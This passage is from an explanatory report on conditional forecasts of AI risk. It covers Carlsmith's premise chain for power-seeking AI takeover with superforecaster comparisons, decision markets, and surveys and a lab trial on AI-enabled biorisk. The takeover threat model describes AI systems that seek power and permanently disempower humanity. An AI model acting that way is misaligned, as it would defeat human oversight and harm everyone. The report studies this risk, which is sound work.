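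Splitting up the total also shows what forecasters disagree about. A second forecaster who accepts the 2% and the 0.2% but gives the capability a 90% chance will put the total risk at 1.82%, about two and a half times the first forecaster's figure. If the capability arrives, both will put the risk at 2%. A third forecaster who accepts the 30% and the 0.2% but puts the risk given the capability at 10% will reach a total of 3.14%. If the capability arrives, the first and third forecasters will be further apart, at 2% and 10%.

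A conditional forecast can also be combined with a distribution of arrival dates. The next table uses the distribution from the invented forecast at the start of the report and assumes a yearly risk of 0.2% until the capability arrives and 2% from the following January.

| Year | Chance that the capability exists on January 1 | Risk of an attack that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% | 0.38% |
| 2029 | 35% | 0.83% |
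| 2030 | 55% | 1.19% |
| 2031 | 65% | 1.37% |
| 2032 | 75% | 1.55% |

Over the five years, the chance of at least one attack is about 5%. The calculation treats the risk as constant once the capability exists. A forecaster who expects defences to improve, or more people to get access, would need a separate conditional probability for each year after the capability arrives.

### Carlsmith's six premises

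The same arithmetic works for several conditions in a row. The probability that A, B and C all happen is P(A) times P(B given A) times P(C given A and B). In a well-known example, Joe Carlsmith of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy estimated the chance that by 2070 AI systems would seek power in ways nobody intended and end up permanently in control (*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith, 2022). He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking and persuasion, and that also make and carry out plans and understand what they could achieve with power over people.

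The estimates date from April 2021. The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters about the same premises, and its combined figures are from May 2023. Each probability in the table assumes that all the premises above it are true. The columns headed "so far" give the product of the probabilities down to each row.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | So far | Super-forecasters | So far |
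|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
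| That is an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic loss of humanity's future prospects | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The totals differ by a factor of about 25, but the superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, including how hard it is to make such systems safe. After four premises the estimates are close, with Carlsmith at 14% and the superforecasters at 10% for a trillion dollars of damage. Nearly all the difference in the totals comes from the last two premises. The superforecasters thought people would almost certainly contain the damage, and many doubted that permanent rule by AI would be a catastrophe. That doubt is largely an ethical judgment, and a good record in forecasting tournaments does little to qualify someone to make it.

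When asked for an overall probability, the superforecasters gave a median of 1%, but multiplying their medians for each premise gives 0.2%. Such a gap can arise even if every forecaster is consistent, because multiplying a group's medians can give a probability that hardly anyone in the group believes. Suppose three people judge two premises, and one gives 10% and 10%, another 10% and 90%, and the third 90% and 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, and these multiply to 1%, but the median of the three people's own products is 9%.

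The wording of questions also made a difference. The same project found a 40% chance of AGI by 2070, half the figure for the systems Carlsmith described. The definitions differ, but Carlsmith questioned whether they differ enough to explain such a gap. Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters' views, partly because their record on questions about the distant future is less proven.

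### The multiple-stage fallacy

Critics of this method say that multiplying a long chain of conditional probabilities gives a low result almost regardless of the subject. The entry *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, which quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates this with a forecast that the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. A 50% chance at each of the remaining two would have given him a 25% chance of winning, but prediction markets gave him 75%.

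The multiplication follows a basic rule of probability, and the errors come from the numbers people put into it. When people estimate the later stages, they find it hard to imagine that the earlier ones have really happened. After winning the early primaries, Trump was a much stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind in August. Some stages may also be unnecessary. Trump won enough delegates to avoid the convention fight that was supposed to be the sixth stage. Finally, people are reluctant to give probabilities close to 100%. Six stages at 80% each multiply to 26%, and twelve to 7%, so a sceptic can lower the result just by listing more stages.

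Yudkowsky recommends giving up the method of multiplying the probabilities of successive premises. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares gave the premises of a three-premise version of the argument 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. Carlsmith's total for that version was about 5%. Soares thought even 77% was a bit too low, and that the multiple-stage fallacy was probably one of the reasons.

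Carlsmith had already acknowledged all three problems. The report treats the product of its premises' probabilities as a lower bound, and suggests adding a percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit the premises. It also restates the argument with fewer premises, and again with premises about things going well. But Carlsmith points out that a single direct estimate can hide how many things have to happen. In a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith rejected the idea that people should stop breaking claims into parts.

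*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite error, in which listing many separate routes to an outcome can inflate its probability. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a total of about 65%, and adding a few percentage points to each route would push the total much higher.

Silver's case is weaker evidence than it looks, since an event given a 2% chance does sometimes happen. His forecast for the later stages is stronger evidence than the 2%. Carlsmith and Soares were 72 percentage points apart on the same three premises, so the structure of the argument can't explain much of the gap between them. Carlsmith's shorter version is a weak check on the longer one because he deliberately kept the probabilities consistent between them. A better check is to ask forecasters for the overall probability as well as the probability of each premise, and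 have them explain any difference between the overall figure and the one their premises imply. Good Judgment's survey included a question of this sort.

A chain also stays useful only if its author updates it. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising the overall probability to above 10%. The note gives no new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell whether Carlsmith now expected powerful AI sooner or was more pessimistic about controlling it.

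### Scoring when the condition may never happen

If no institute reports the capability by the end of 2027, the forecast of a 2% risk is void and gets no score. This rule multiplies the forecaster's expected penalty by the chance that the condition is met, so an honest forecast still minimises the penalty, provided the forecaster can't influence that chance.

With the logarithmic score, the penalties for a forecast of the capability and a conditional forecast of an attack add up to the penalty for a single forecast of the combined outcome. Suppose a forecaster gave a 30% probability that the capability would arrive and a 2% probability of an attack if it did. If the capability arrives and no attack follows, the penalty is 1.20 for the first forecast (minus the natural logarithm of 0.3) and 0.02 for the second (minus the natural logarithm of 0.98). The sum, 1.22, is the penalty for a single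 forecast of 29.4% that the capability would arrive without an attack. If the capability doesn't arrive, the forecaster is scored only on the 70% they gave to that outcome.

Voiding leaves few forecasts to score. Someone who makes a hundred conditional forecasts, each with a 10% chance of its condition being met, can expect about ten scores. Those ten are also a biased sample. If the conditions are all dangerous capabilities, more of them will be met when AI progresses quickly, so the record will mostly show how well the forecaster predicts a world of fast progress. Similarly, forecasts that assume a strict new law are scored only where politicians were worried enough to pass one.

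For rare disasters, even when the condition is met, a year's outcome usually does little to show which forecast is better. Suppose one forecaster says that the yearly risk of an attack is 2% if the capability exists, and another says 0.2%. A year without an attack favours the lower figure by only 0.998 to 0.98. It would take about 126 such years to favour it by ten to one, whereas a single attack would favour the higher figure by that much. Abaluck therefore wants forecasters to practise on things that happen more often, such as model release dates, benchmark results and minor security incidents. Success at these would show that a forecaster is well informed and careful, but not that their estimate for a rare disaster was right.

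Betting markets have an additional problem with void conditions, because traders have little reason to correct a price if the bet will probably be cancelled. In 2024 the play-money platform Manifold ran a market on whether Kamala Harris would win the presidency with each possible running mate. In *How I learned to stop trusting prediction markets*, a trader describes spending play money worth at most 20 cents to raise Harris's estimated chance with Gretchen Whitmer from 38% to 44%, which matched her overall chance. The trader expected Harris to choose someone else, which would return all but less than half a penny in fees. Manifold's politics newsletter then used the market as evidence that Whitmer was a viable choice. The newsletter's writer later admitted that this was sloppy, but thought conditional markets could still be useful if the condition had more than a 25% chance.

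One way round this is to ask two questions that can't be void, the chance of the condition and the chance that the condition and the outcome both happen. Dividing the second by the first gives the conditional probability. When the condition is unlikely, though, the division magnifies small errors. If the condition has a 4% chance and both have a 2% chance of happening together, the conditional probability is 50%, but an error of one percentage point in the 2% figure would make it 25% or 75%.

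### Why the risk given a policy is not the policy's effect

Forecasters may well give a higher estimate of danger for a world in which governments pause AI development than for one in which they don't, even if they think pausing makes everyone safer. This is because governments are more likely to pause when they have seen something frightening.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that alarming evidence appears, and that a pause would halve the risk of disaster whether or not the evidence appears.

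| | Alarming evidence (20%) | No alarming evidence (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that governments pause | 80% | 5% |
| Risk of disaster with a pause | 5% | 0.5% |
| Risk of disaster without a pause | 10% | 1% |

Governments pause in 20% of cases, and in 80% of those they have seen alarming evidence. When they pause, the risk is 5% if they have seen such evidence and 0.5% if they haven't, so the risk given a pause is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 0.5% = 4.1%. The risk given no pause is about 1.5%, because most cases without a pause involve no alarming evidence. Both conditional forecasts are correct, but comparing them makes a pause appear to nearly triple the risk.

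To find the effect of pausing, the forecaster has to imagine someone imposing the pause regardless of the evidence. The risk is then 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 1.4%, compared with 2.8% if someone rules out a pause regardless of the evidence. Statisticians write the 1.4% risk as P(disaster | do(pause)) to distinguish it from P(disaster | pause).

Forecasts of harm given a capability have the same limitation. The gap between 2% and 0.2% in the earlier example is not necessarily caused by the capability, because a world with such a model probably also has more capable AI in other fields, and perhaps better defences. Abaluck agrees that forecasts of a policy's effects are in principle more relevant to decisions, but expects them to depend heavily on the policy's details. In Abaluck's view, a high conditional risk shows that some action is needed but not which action to take.

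### The dispute over conditional markets

The economist Robin Hanson has argued since 1999 that organisations should make decisions with conditional betting markets. Voters or owners would choose a goal, traders would bet on how well each option would achieve it, and the organisation would adopt the option with the best price. Bets on the other options would be cancelled. Hanson calls this system futarchy when a government uses it.

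The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, objects that such markets estimate P(A | B) when the decision-maker needs P(A | do(B)). People with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they also tend to be thinner and richer and to smoke less, and randomised trials suggest taking the vitamin has at most a small effect. A market on deaths given high vitamin D would reflect these other differences as well as any effect of the vitamin. Similarly, traders might think Tesla would do slightly better without Elon Musk, but have heard a rumour that the chair of its board hates him. If the chair fired him, traders would be more inclined to believe the rumour and would expect her to do other things that hurt the company. The share price conditional on his firing would therefore be low, even though traders thought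 the firing itself would help.

Hanson calls this problem decision selection bias. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he argues that it arises only when the decision-maker uses information that the market prices don't include, and that it is rare overall. He suggests letting insiders trade, announcing clearly when the decision will be made, and letting the prices determine the decision.

Dynomight replied that letting prices decide doesn't solve the problem, and gave an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. When the market closes, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price and cancels the bets on the other. Coin A is the better choice, but traders will pay more for B if they expect to learn more about it before the close. If B turns out to be the heads coin, its price rises,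 the organiser flips it and each contract pays a dollar. Otherwise its price collapses and everyone who bet on it gets their money back, so paying 90 cents for B is almost free of risk.

Bolton Bailey, a Manifold user, ran this market with play money and promised to reveal, 24 hours before it closed, what coin B was. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, coin B quickly rose to about 90%. The article accepts the result but compares it to gerrymandering, a real defect that careful design can limit.

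In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agreed that the price of coin B would be badly biased. The bias arises only when new information comes out after traders set the prices and before the decision is made, so Hanson advises avoiding that sequence. If nobody knows when the decision will come, the organiser can hold a market just before each possible decision time, with "wait" as one of the options.

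Hanson and Dynomight agree about the mechanism and disagree mainly about how easily organisers can avoid it. Dynomight's criticism seems more relevant to AI policy. A government that pauses AI development will probably do so because of something it learned after the forecasters answered, perhaps from intelligence or from a company's internal tests. Hanson warns about this sequence, and most published forecasts about AI policy come from surveys that aren't used to make decisions. Hanson's remedies would also require AI companies to share what they know or let their employees trade on it. Dynomight still sees some value in conditional markets, and suggests treating them like any other observational statistics.

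### Honest answers need some random decisions

A forecaster whose answers affect a decision may have a reason to lie. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, describes a manager who will hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market puts the chance at 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B. An expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. If the expert honestly raises A to 70%, the manager still hires B, the bets on A are void, and the expert earns nothing. The expert can earn more by also pushing B's figure below 70%, so that the manager hires A and the expert is paid for correcting A's price.

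Chen and colleagues proved that a scoring method can always make honesty the single best answer if and only if every option has some chance of being chosen. The condition is necessary because, if the manager will certainly not hire A, two experts who differ only about A expect the same score from any given report. No scoring method can then make each of them strictly prefer their own honest answer.

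If every option has some chance of being chosen, the manager can divide each score by the chosen option's probability. For an option with a 5% chance, the manager pays the expert 20 times the normal score. On average the two factors cancel out (0.05 × 20 = 1), so the expert gains nothing by influencing the decision. But the largest possible payment grows without limit as the chance of choosing an option approaches zero.

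The manager also has to make some bad choices on purpose. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes avoiding this by having experts forecast an observable proxy for the consequences of each option, so their scores don't depend on which option the manager chooses. For dangerous capabilities, this approach would have the same weakness as proxy tests.

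Randomising is hardest to accept when the stakes are high. A regulator who used forecasts to approve AI models would have to release some of the models that forecasters considered too dangerous. Hanson suggests a milder version for policy proposals, which is to randomly reject about 5% of those that the market would otherwise have accepted. For AI, this would mean holding back one in 20 models that had passed. This would give better estimates of what happens when a model is held back. But the estimates for approved models could still be biased, as Hanson acknowledges for policy proposals in general, and a regulator worried about harm needs those estimates most.

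Randomising also doesn't help if forecasters care about the decision itself. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) makes this point about agents with a stake in the outcome. An AI company that forecasts the risk of its own model has such a stake, because approval is worth far more to it than any accuracy score.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

People react to forecasts even when no rule requires them to, which Sarma and colleagues call reflexivity. A warning can prevent the disaster it predicts, making the forecaster look wrong. A confident prediction of rapid progress can attract the investment that makes it come true.

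Sometimes no single forecast can be right, because people react to the number published. Suppose the risk of a disaster is 20% if the government does nothing and 2% if it acts, and the government will act if the published forecast is above 10%. A forecast of 20% would make the government act, lowering the risk to 2%, while a forecast of 2% would leave the risk at 20%. A correct forecast is possible if the reaction is more gradual. For example, if each percentage point in the forecast prompts enough work to take one point off the original 20%, a forecast of 10% will be correct. But an official could easily mistake that 10% for the risk before anyone acts, when it is the risk that remains after people have reacted to the forecast.

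Even forecasts that don't mention a policy include a guess about how people will respond. Carlsmith put the chance of trillion-dollar damage at 65% rather than higher, partly because smaller failures would probably come first and people would try to correct them. If his overall estimate of 5% reassured readers and they did less about those failures, that estimate would be too low.

Forecasters usually address this problem by stating the policy assumption. The forecaster in the example can publish both figures, 20% if the government does nothing and 2% if it acts, and the government's choice won't make either one wrong. Abaluck's proposed forecasts assume that companies' current and planned research continues, so a pause wouldn't count against them. The AI Futures Project states an assumption about deliberate slowdowns, so a slowdown wouldn't count against its dates either.

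Stating what the government does solves only part of the problem. Other people can still react to the forecast, such as a rival company that reads a forecast of rapid progress and speeds up. The conditional forecast also isn't an estimate of the policy's effect, because governments that do nothing will often be the ones that have seen nothing alarming. And a warning that persuades governments to act makes its own condition false. If governments respond to the AI Futures Project's forecast by substantially slowing AI development in 2027, the forecast will be void, and nobody will find out whether it was right.

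## Biological risk: conditional forecasts compared with results

Biological risk is one of the few areas where the condition in a conditional forecast has been met. In two surveys, forecasters estimated how much particular AI capabilities would raise the risk of an epidemic, and researchers then measured those capabilities. AI passed a written virology test at least five years earlier than most forecasters expected, but it helped novices in a laboratory much less than most had expected.

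### The first survey

Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% said they had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory research. Respondents estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then repeated the estimate for 13 scenarios, each assuming that AI had achieved a particular result in the first quarter of 2026.

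The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, gives the experts' median answers. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.

| Assumption | Risk of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a written troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
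| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and on sales of made-to-order DNA | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers. FRI also asked about AI that does well on long written questions about creating biological threats, and about AI that lets 10% of non-experts, rather than half, make the virus. Some of the other scenarios raised the experts' median by about as much as the virology test did.

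An official can turn these percentages into a minimum number of expected deaths. An epidemic counts only if it kills more than 100,000 people, so a yearly risk of 0.3% means at least 300 expected deaths a year, and 1.5% at least 1,500. Safeguards that lower the risk from 1.25% to 0.4% would save at least 850 lives a year on average, and the official can compare that number with the cost of the safeguards.

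The written test produced a higher figure than the influenza scenario, which is odd because answering questions about experiments is at most a step towards helping half of all non-experts make a live virus. The difference is small for a survey of this size, and some respondents may have assumed that an AI as good as top virologists would also help trained people make something worse than influenza. But respondents may also have been reacting to the general idea of AI becoming very good at biology, and paying less attention to the exact condition.

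*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reached a similar result with a different method, a model of attacks by people working alone. It estimates that AI could raise the yearly risk from such attacks from 0.15% to 1.0%. Reviewers' median estimates were close to these. The two estimates aren't fully independent, because FRI helped run the survey of reviewers.

### Meeting the condition

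The test in the survey was the Virology Capabilities Test, made by the pandemic-prevention nonprofit SecureBio. It has 322 questions on practical virology. Many involve working out why an experiment failed, and some include images. It covers methods that people could misuse but leaves out openly hazardous material.

Most respondents thought AI wouldn't match the best team of virologists until after 2030. In April 2025, about two months after the survey closed, FRI and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already did. Luca Righetti, writing for METR (2026), notes that o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialities. A year after the o3 finding, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and beat every human expert who had taken the test.

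TIME reported the survey under a headline saying that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely. The reasoning was that the experts had put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched the virologists, and AI had now matched them.

Whether that follows depends on what else the experts learned. A forecaster might have thought there was a 5% chance that AI would match the team by early 2026, and put the risk of an epidemic at 1.5% if it did and 0.3% overall. Those estimates imply a risk of about 0.24% if AI fell short, since 0.05 × 1.5% + 0.95 × 0.24% is roughly 0.3%. If the forecaster then learns only that AI has matched the team, they should raise their overall estimate to 1.5%.

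In practice, forecasters would also learn which AI had passed the test. Someone who expected this result in the 2030s might have pictured a system far better than o3 at everything else too. After seeing o3 pass, they could reasonably conclude that the test was easier than they had thought and settle on a figure below 1.5%. Revising the conditional forecast in this way is legitimate, but it makes the original 1.5% a poor guide to what they believe now.

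The survey's most encouraging figure, 0.4%, also depends on conditions that may not be met. Governments would have to require developers to keep the weights of the most capable models private. Developers would have to protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give forbidden help. Major economies would have to make companies that sell made-to-order DNA and RNA screen their customers and orders. Respondents thought these measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. Some of that reduction may reflect other precautions that respondents assumed, since governments that pass such laws are probably more careful in other ways.

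According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), an open-weight model, which anyone can download, was among the high scorers on the virology test by November 2026. The assumption that the best virology models would stay closed is therefore already in doubt. This matters because people can retrain open-weight models to remove their safeguards.

### The trial with novices

The written test measures how well an AI answers questions. The research nonprofit Active Site ran a randomised trial from June to August 2025 to find out whether such answers help people do laboratory work. It recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

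Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the researchers randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, where they had to work out for themselves which methods and materials to use. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

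The study had five tasks. Three of them (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) were the "core" tasks, which together stand in for building a virus from scratch. The main question, fixed in advance, was how many people would complete all three. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rate for each task.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
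|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| **All three core tasks** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The bottom row represents five people in the internet group and four in the AI group. These numbers are too small to show whether AI slightly lowered people's success rate or raised it a good deal. The ratio of the two groups' success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

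Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The real rates were so low that the trial was much less sensitive than intended. They calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant about 12% of the AI group completing the core tasks. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have meant about 17% completing them.

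The other measurements mostly favour AI. People in the AI group who succeeded at growing cells did so about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group did better on 21 of them. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it still makes a modest benefit more plausible than no benefit.

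### What the forecasters had expected

Before the results were known, FRI asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give these median forecasts for completing all three core tasks:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
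| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| **Result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The biosecurity experts' medians were between those of the other two groups.

The trial is strong evidence against the forecasts, although it provides little evidence about whether AI helps slightly. If each of the 77 people in the AI group had a 27% chance of success, the probability of four or fewer succeeding would be about one in a million. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, it would be about one in 280.

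The superforecasters came closest in both columns, and the virologists were furthest off, though Parry and colleagues warn that the groups were small and the differences between them could be due to chance. Although the superforecasters better predicted how many novices could make a virus, the virologists may have better predicted how much difference AI makes. The virologists greatly overestimated how well novices would do with or without AI, but their two medians imply that AI multiplies success by only about 1.3. The superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. The trial's pooled estimate of 1.4 is closer to the virologists' ratio.

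### Why passing the test didn't mean helping the novices

The novices in the AI group could use o3, the same model that had matched the best team of virologists, so a weaker model can't explain the gap between the two results. The gap must come from the difference between answering a virology question and getting a beginner to succeed in the lab.

Experts wrote the test questions in technical language and included the relevant details. A novice whose cells are dying may not know which details matter, or notice when the answer is wrong. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. The models also often suggested the wrong sequences or materials in the DNA task, so although the AI group asked for materials sooner, it was no more likely to ask for the right ones.

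Difficulty with asking questions probably isn't the whole explanation. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on written and computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet. Novices can evidently get a lot of useful biology out of a model when they can type the answer. Much of the difficulty in the laboratory seems to lie in skills that are hard to convey in text. Both groups in Active Site's trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

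The written test was a proxy for what worried forecasters. A high score raises the risk of an epidemic only if the model's advice works for the person asking, that person carries out every stage, and the result spreads. Reflection AI likewise describes the virology test as a measure of knowledge rather than of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. The respondents who said 1.5% were guessing at all the steps after the test score. The trial measured the first of these steps, for one kind of user, and found the connection weaker than expected.

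That is a reason to lower the 1.5%, but not all the way back to the original 0.3%. The trial involved beginners, and people with some training may get more from the same advice. It lasted eight weeks, while a determined attacker could take longer. But the researchers also supplied all the equipment and materials, simplified some tasks and never asked participants to combine the tasks into one project. These conditions made success easier than it would be for an attacker.

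The models have also improved a great deal since the summer of 2025. Better models can fix errors such as wrong DNA sequences, but not clumsy lab work. Active Site says it wants to repeat the trial regularly, but no later results seem to have appeared, so the best evidence on novices concerns AI that is now well over a year old.

### Whether people updated as they had said they would

FRI's second group also estimated the risk of an epidemic in 2028. Its definition was slightly broader, covering outbreaks from laboratory accidents as well as attacks that cause at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was again 0.3%.

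Active Site first contacted FRI about the trial in August 2025, so these forecasts came after o3 had passed the virology test. If the second group had agreed with the first group's conditional forecast and thought its condition had been met, their median should have been around 1.5%. At least three-quarters of them gave 1% or less.

The two groups were made up of different people, so it would be unfair to call this a failure to update. Some in the second group may not have heard of the test result or thought it important. Others may have been counting on the safeguards that developers had begun to add to their models. Asking the first group again would show whether its members had changed their forecasts, and FRI told TIME in July 2025 that it planned to do so. No follow-up seems to have been published.

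The second survey allows a better check because FRI went back to the same people. It first asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models, and to give the risk of an epidemic for various possible results. Their medians were:

| Novices with AI who complete the core tasks | Risk of an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% (with 5% succeeding on the internet alone) | 0.7% |
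| 50% | 1.3% |

In the middle row, AI makes novices five times as likely to succeed, but the risk only slightly more than doubles. That makes sense if most of the original risk doesn't come from novices. Suppose 0.2 percentage points of the original 0.3% come from accidents and skilled attackers, and the other 0.1 points rise in proportion to novices' success. A fivefold increase gives 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.7%, and a tenfold increase gives 1.2%, close to the median in the last row. That median is also close to the first survey's 1.25% for AI that enables half of non-experts to make influenza, although a different group answered that question.

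Three months after the first round, 65 of the 77 forecasters took part again, having seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 who had forecast the trial's results most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

The forecasters mostly revised their risk estimates in the right direction. They had associated a 5% success rate with a risk of 0.3%, and after hearing that the rate was 5.2% they gave 0.2%, which is about as close as one could expect. Their starting point is harder to explain. The median forecaster had expected 27% of the AI group to succeed, and by the forecasters' own figures a result like that corresponds to a risk of about 0.7%. If they had believed both forecasts, their estimate should have started near 0.7% and fallen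 by more than half.

The comparison is loose, since the hypothetical results were for 2026 and the medians of separate questions needn't be consistent with each other. But it suggests that many respondents chose a familiar low number for the overall risk without working out what their other answers implied. They would have found the mismatch if they had checked their answers against the law of total probability.

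It is also hard to say how much of the change the trial caused. Respondents' estimates ended up much closer together, which Parry and colleagues take as a sign of growing consensus, but some respondents may have moved towards the group after seeing everyone else's answers. The original estimates were far enough apart to allow this, with the middle half running from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The fall in the median from 0.3% to 0.2% is tiny compared with that spread.

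The same forecasters now expect 7% of novices with AI to succeed if Active Site repeats the trial with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. For 2026, the middle half of the forecasts runs from 6% to 7.5%. In a group of 77, one extra success changes the rate by 1.3 percentage points, so the result could easily fall outside that range by luck. The narrow range means the forecasters agree, but they may all be wrong in the same direction, as most of them were the first time.

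### Why epidemics won't settle the question

As with the earlier example of a 2% and a 0.2% risk, one year's outcome provides little evidence about whether 1.5% or 0.3% is right, and finding out would take centuries.

Suppose an observer initially considers annual risks of 0.3% and 1.5% equally likely. A human-caused epidemic is five times as probable in a given year under the higher figure, so a year with one multiplies the odds in favour of that figure by five. A year without one has a probability of 98.5% under the higher figure and 99.7% under the lower, so it multiplies those odds by 0.985/0.997, or about 0.988. In natural logarithms, a year with an epidemic adds 1.609 to the log odds and a year without one subtracts 0.0121.

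If the true risk is 1.5%, the average change per year is

0.015 × 1.609 − 0.985 × 0.0121 ≈ 0.0122.

To be 20 to 1 in favour of the higher figure, the observer needs log odds of ln 20, or about 3.00. Dividing 3.00 by 0.0122 gives roughly 245 years. If the true risk is 0.3% instead, the same calculation gives about 414 years to reach 20 to 1 in favour of the lower figure.

Even these numbers are optimistic, because they depend on the risk staying the same for centuries and on everyone agreeing whether people caused each epidemic. The surveys also covered only 2028, and even an epidemic that year would shift the odds only by a factor of five, which isn't enough to convince someone with good reasons to prefer the lower figure.

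Counting less severe events would help only to a limited extent. Suppose one type of smaller incident were ten times as common, with a yearly risk of 15% under one view and 3% under the other. Telling the two views apart at 20 to 1 would still take about 23 years on average, and the result would apply to large epidemics only if the same ratio held for them.

Forecasts of the earlier steps are much quicker to check. The first survey's dates for the virology test were proved wrong within months, and the results of an eight-week laboratory trial were enough to reject a 27% success rate. A repeat of the trial could show just as quickly whether novices with newer models succeed 7% or 25% of the time, but not whether a 25% success rate means a 0.7% yearly risk of an epidemic. For that part of the forecast, officials will have to rely on judgement and on how well the forecasters can explain their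 numbers.

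## Choosing indicators that carry information

Officials can't wait for an epidemic to test a forecast, so they need earlier indicators, but the virology test predicted poorly what novices could do. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has tried to choose indicators more systematically by asking forecasters which earlier events would change their forecasts, and by how much.

### From an interview to a question

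McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Conditional Trees* on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They defined extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000. A conditional tree is a diagram that starts from a forecast of a distant outcome and branches at earlier events. Each branch shows what the forecast would become if the event happened or didn't.

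The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. The method has five steps:

1. The interviewee gives a probability for the distant outcome, U.
2. The interviewer asks what could happen by an early date, usually 2030, that would raise this probability the most. The interviewee must think the event at least 10% likely.
3. The interviewee picks the best idea, fills in some detail and gives a new probability for U, assuming the event happens. The interviewer then asks for later events, usually by 2050 and 2070, that would raise it further.
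4. Question writers turn each event into a question with a clear yes or no answer.
5. A panel of forecasters estimates how likely each event is, and how likely U would be if it happened.

The 10% rule exists because people tend to name dramatic events that will almost certainly never happen, though the interviewers found that many did so anyway. When someone's estimate of U was already very high, the interviewers sometimes asked for events that would lower it instead.

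The fourth step takes the most work. One expert worried about AI locking large numbers of people out of an important part of life, for instance by blacklisting them. The answer to the finished question is yes if, by 2030, AI systems in some country have cut off at least 1% of the population from their money for a year, kept at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election, or done one of several similar things. The writers also adjusted thresholds that would have made an event nearly certain or nearly impossible, because forecasters learn little from a question whose answer they can already predict.

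### Measuring what an answer is worth

To compare the questions, McCaslin and colleagues calculated the value of information of each one. If c is the event in the question, the formula is

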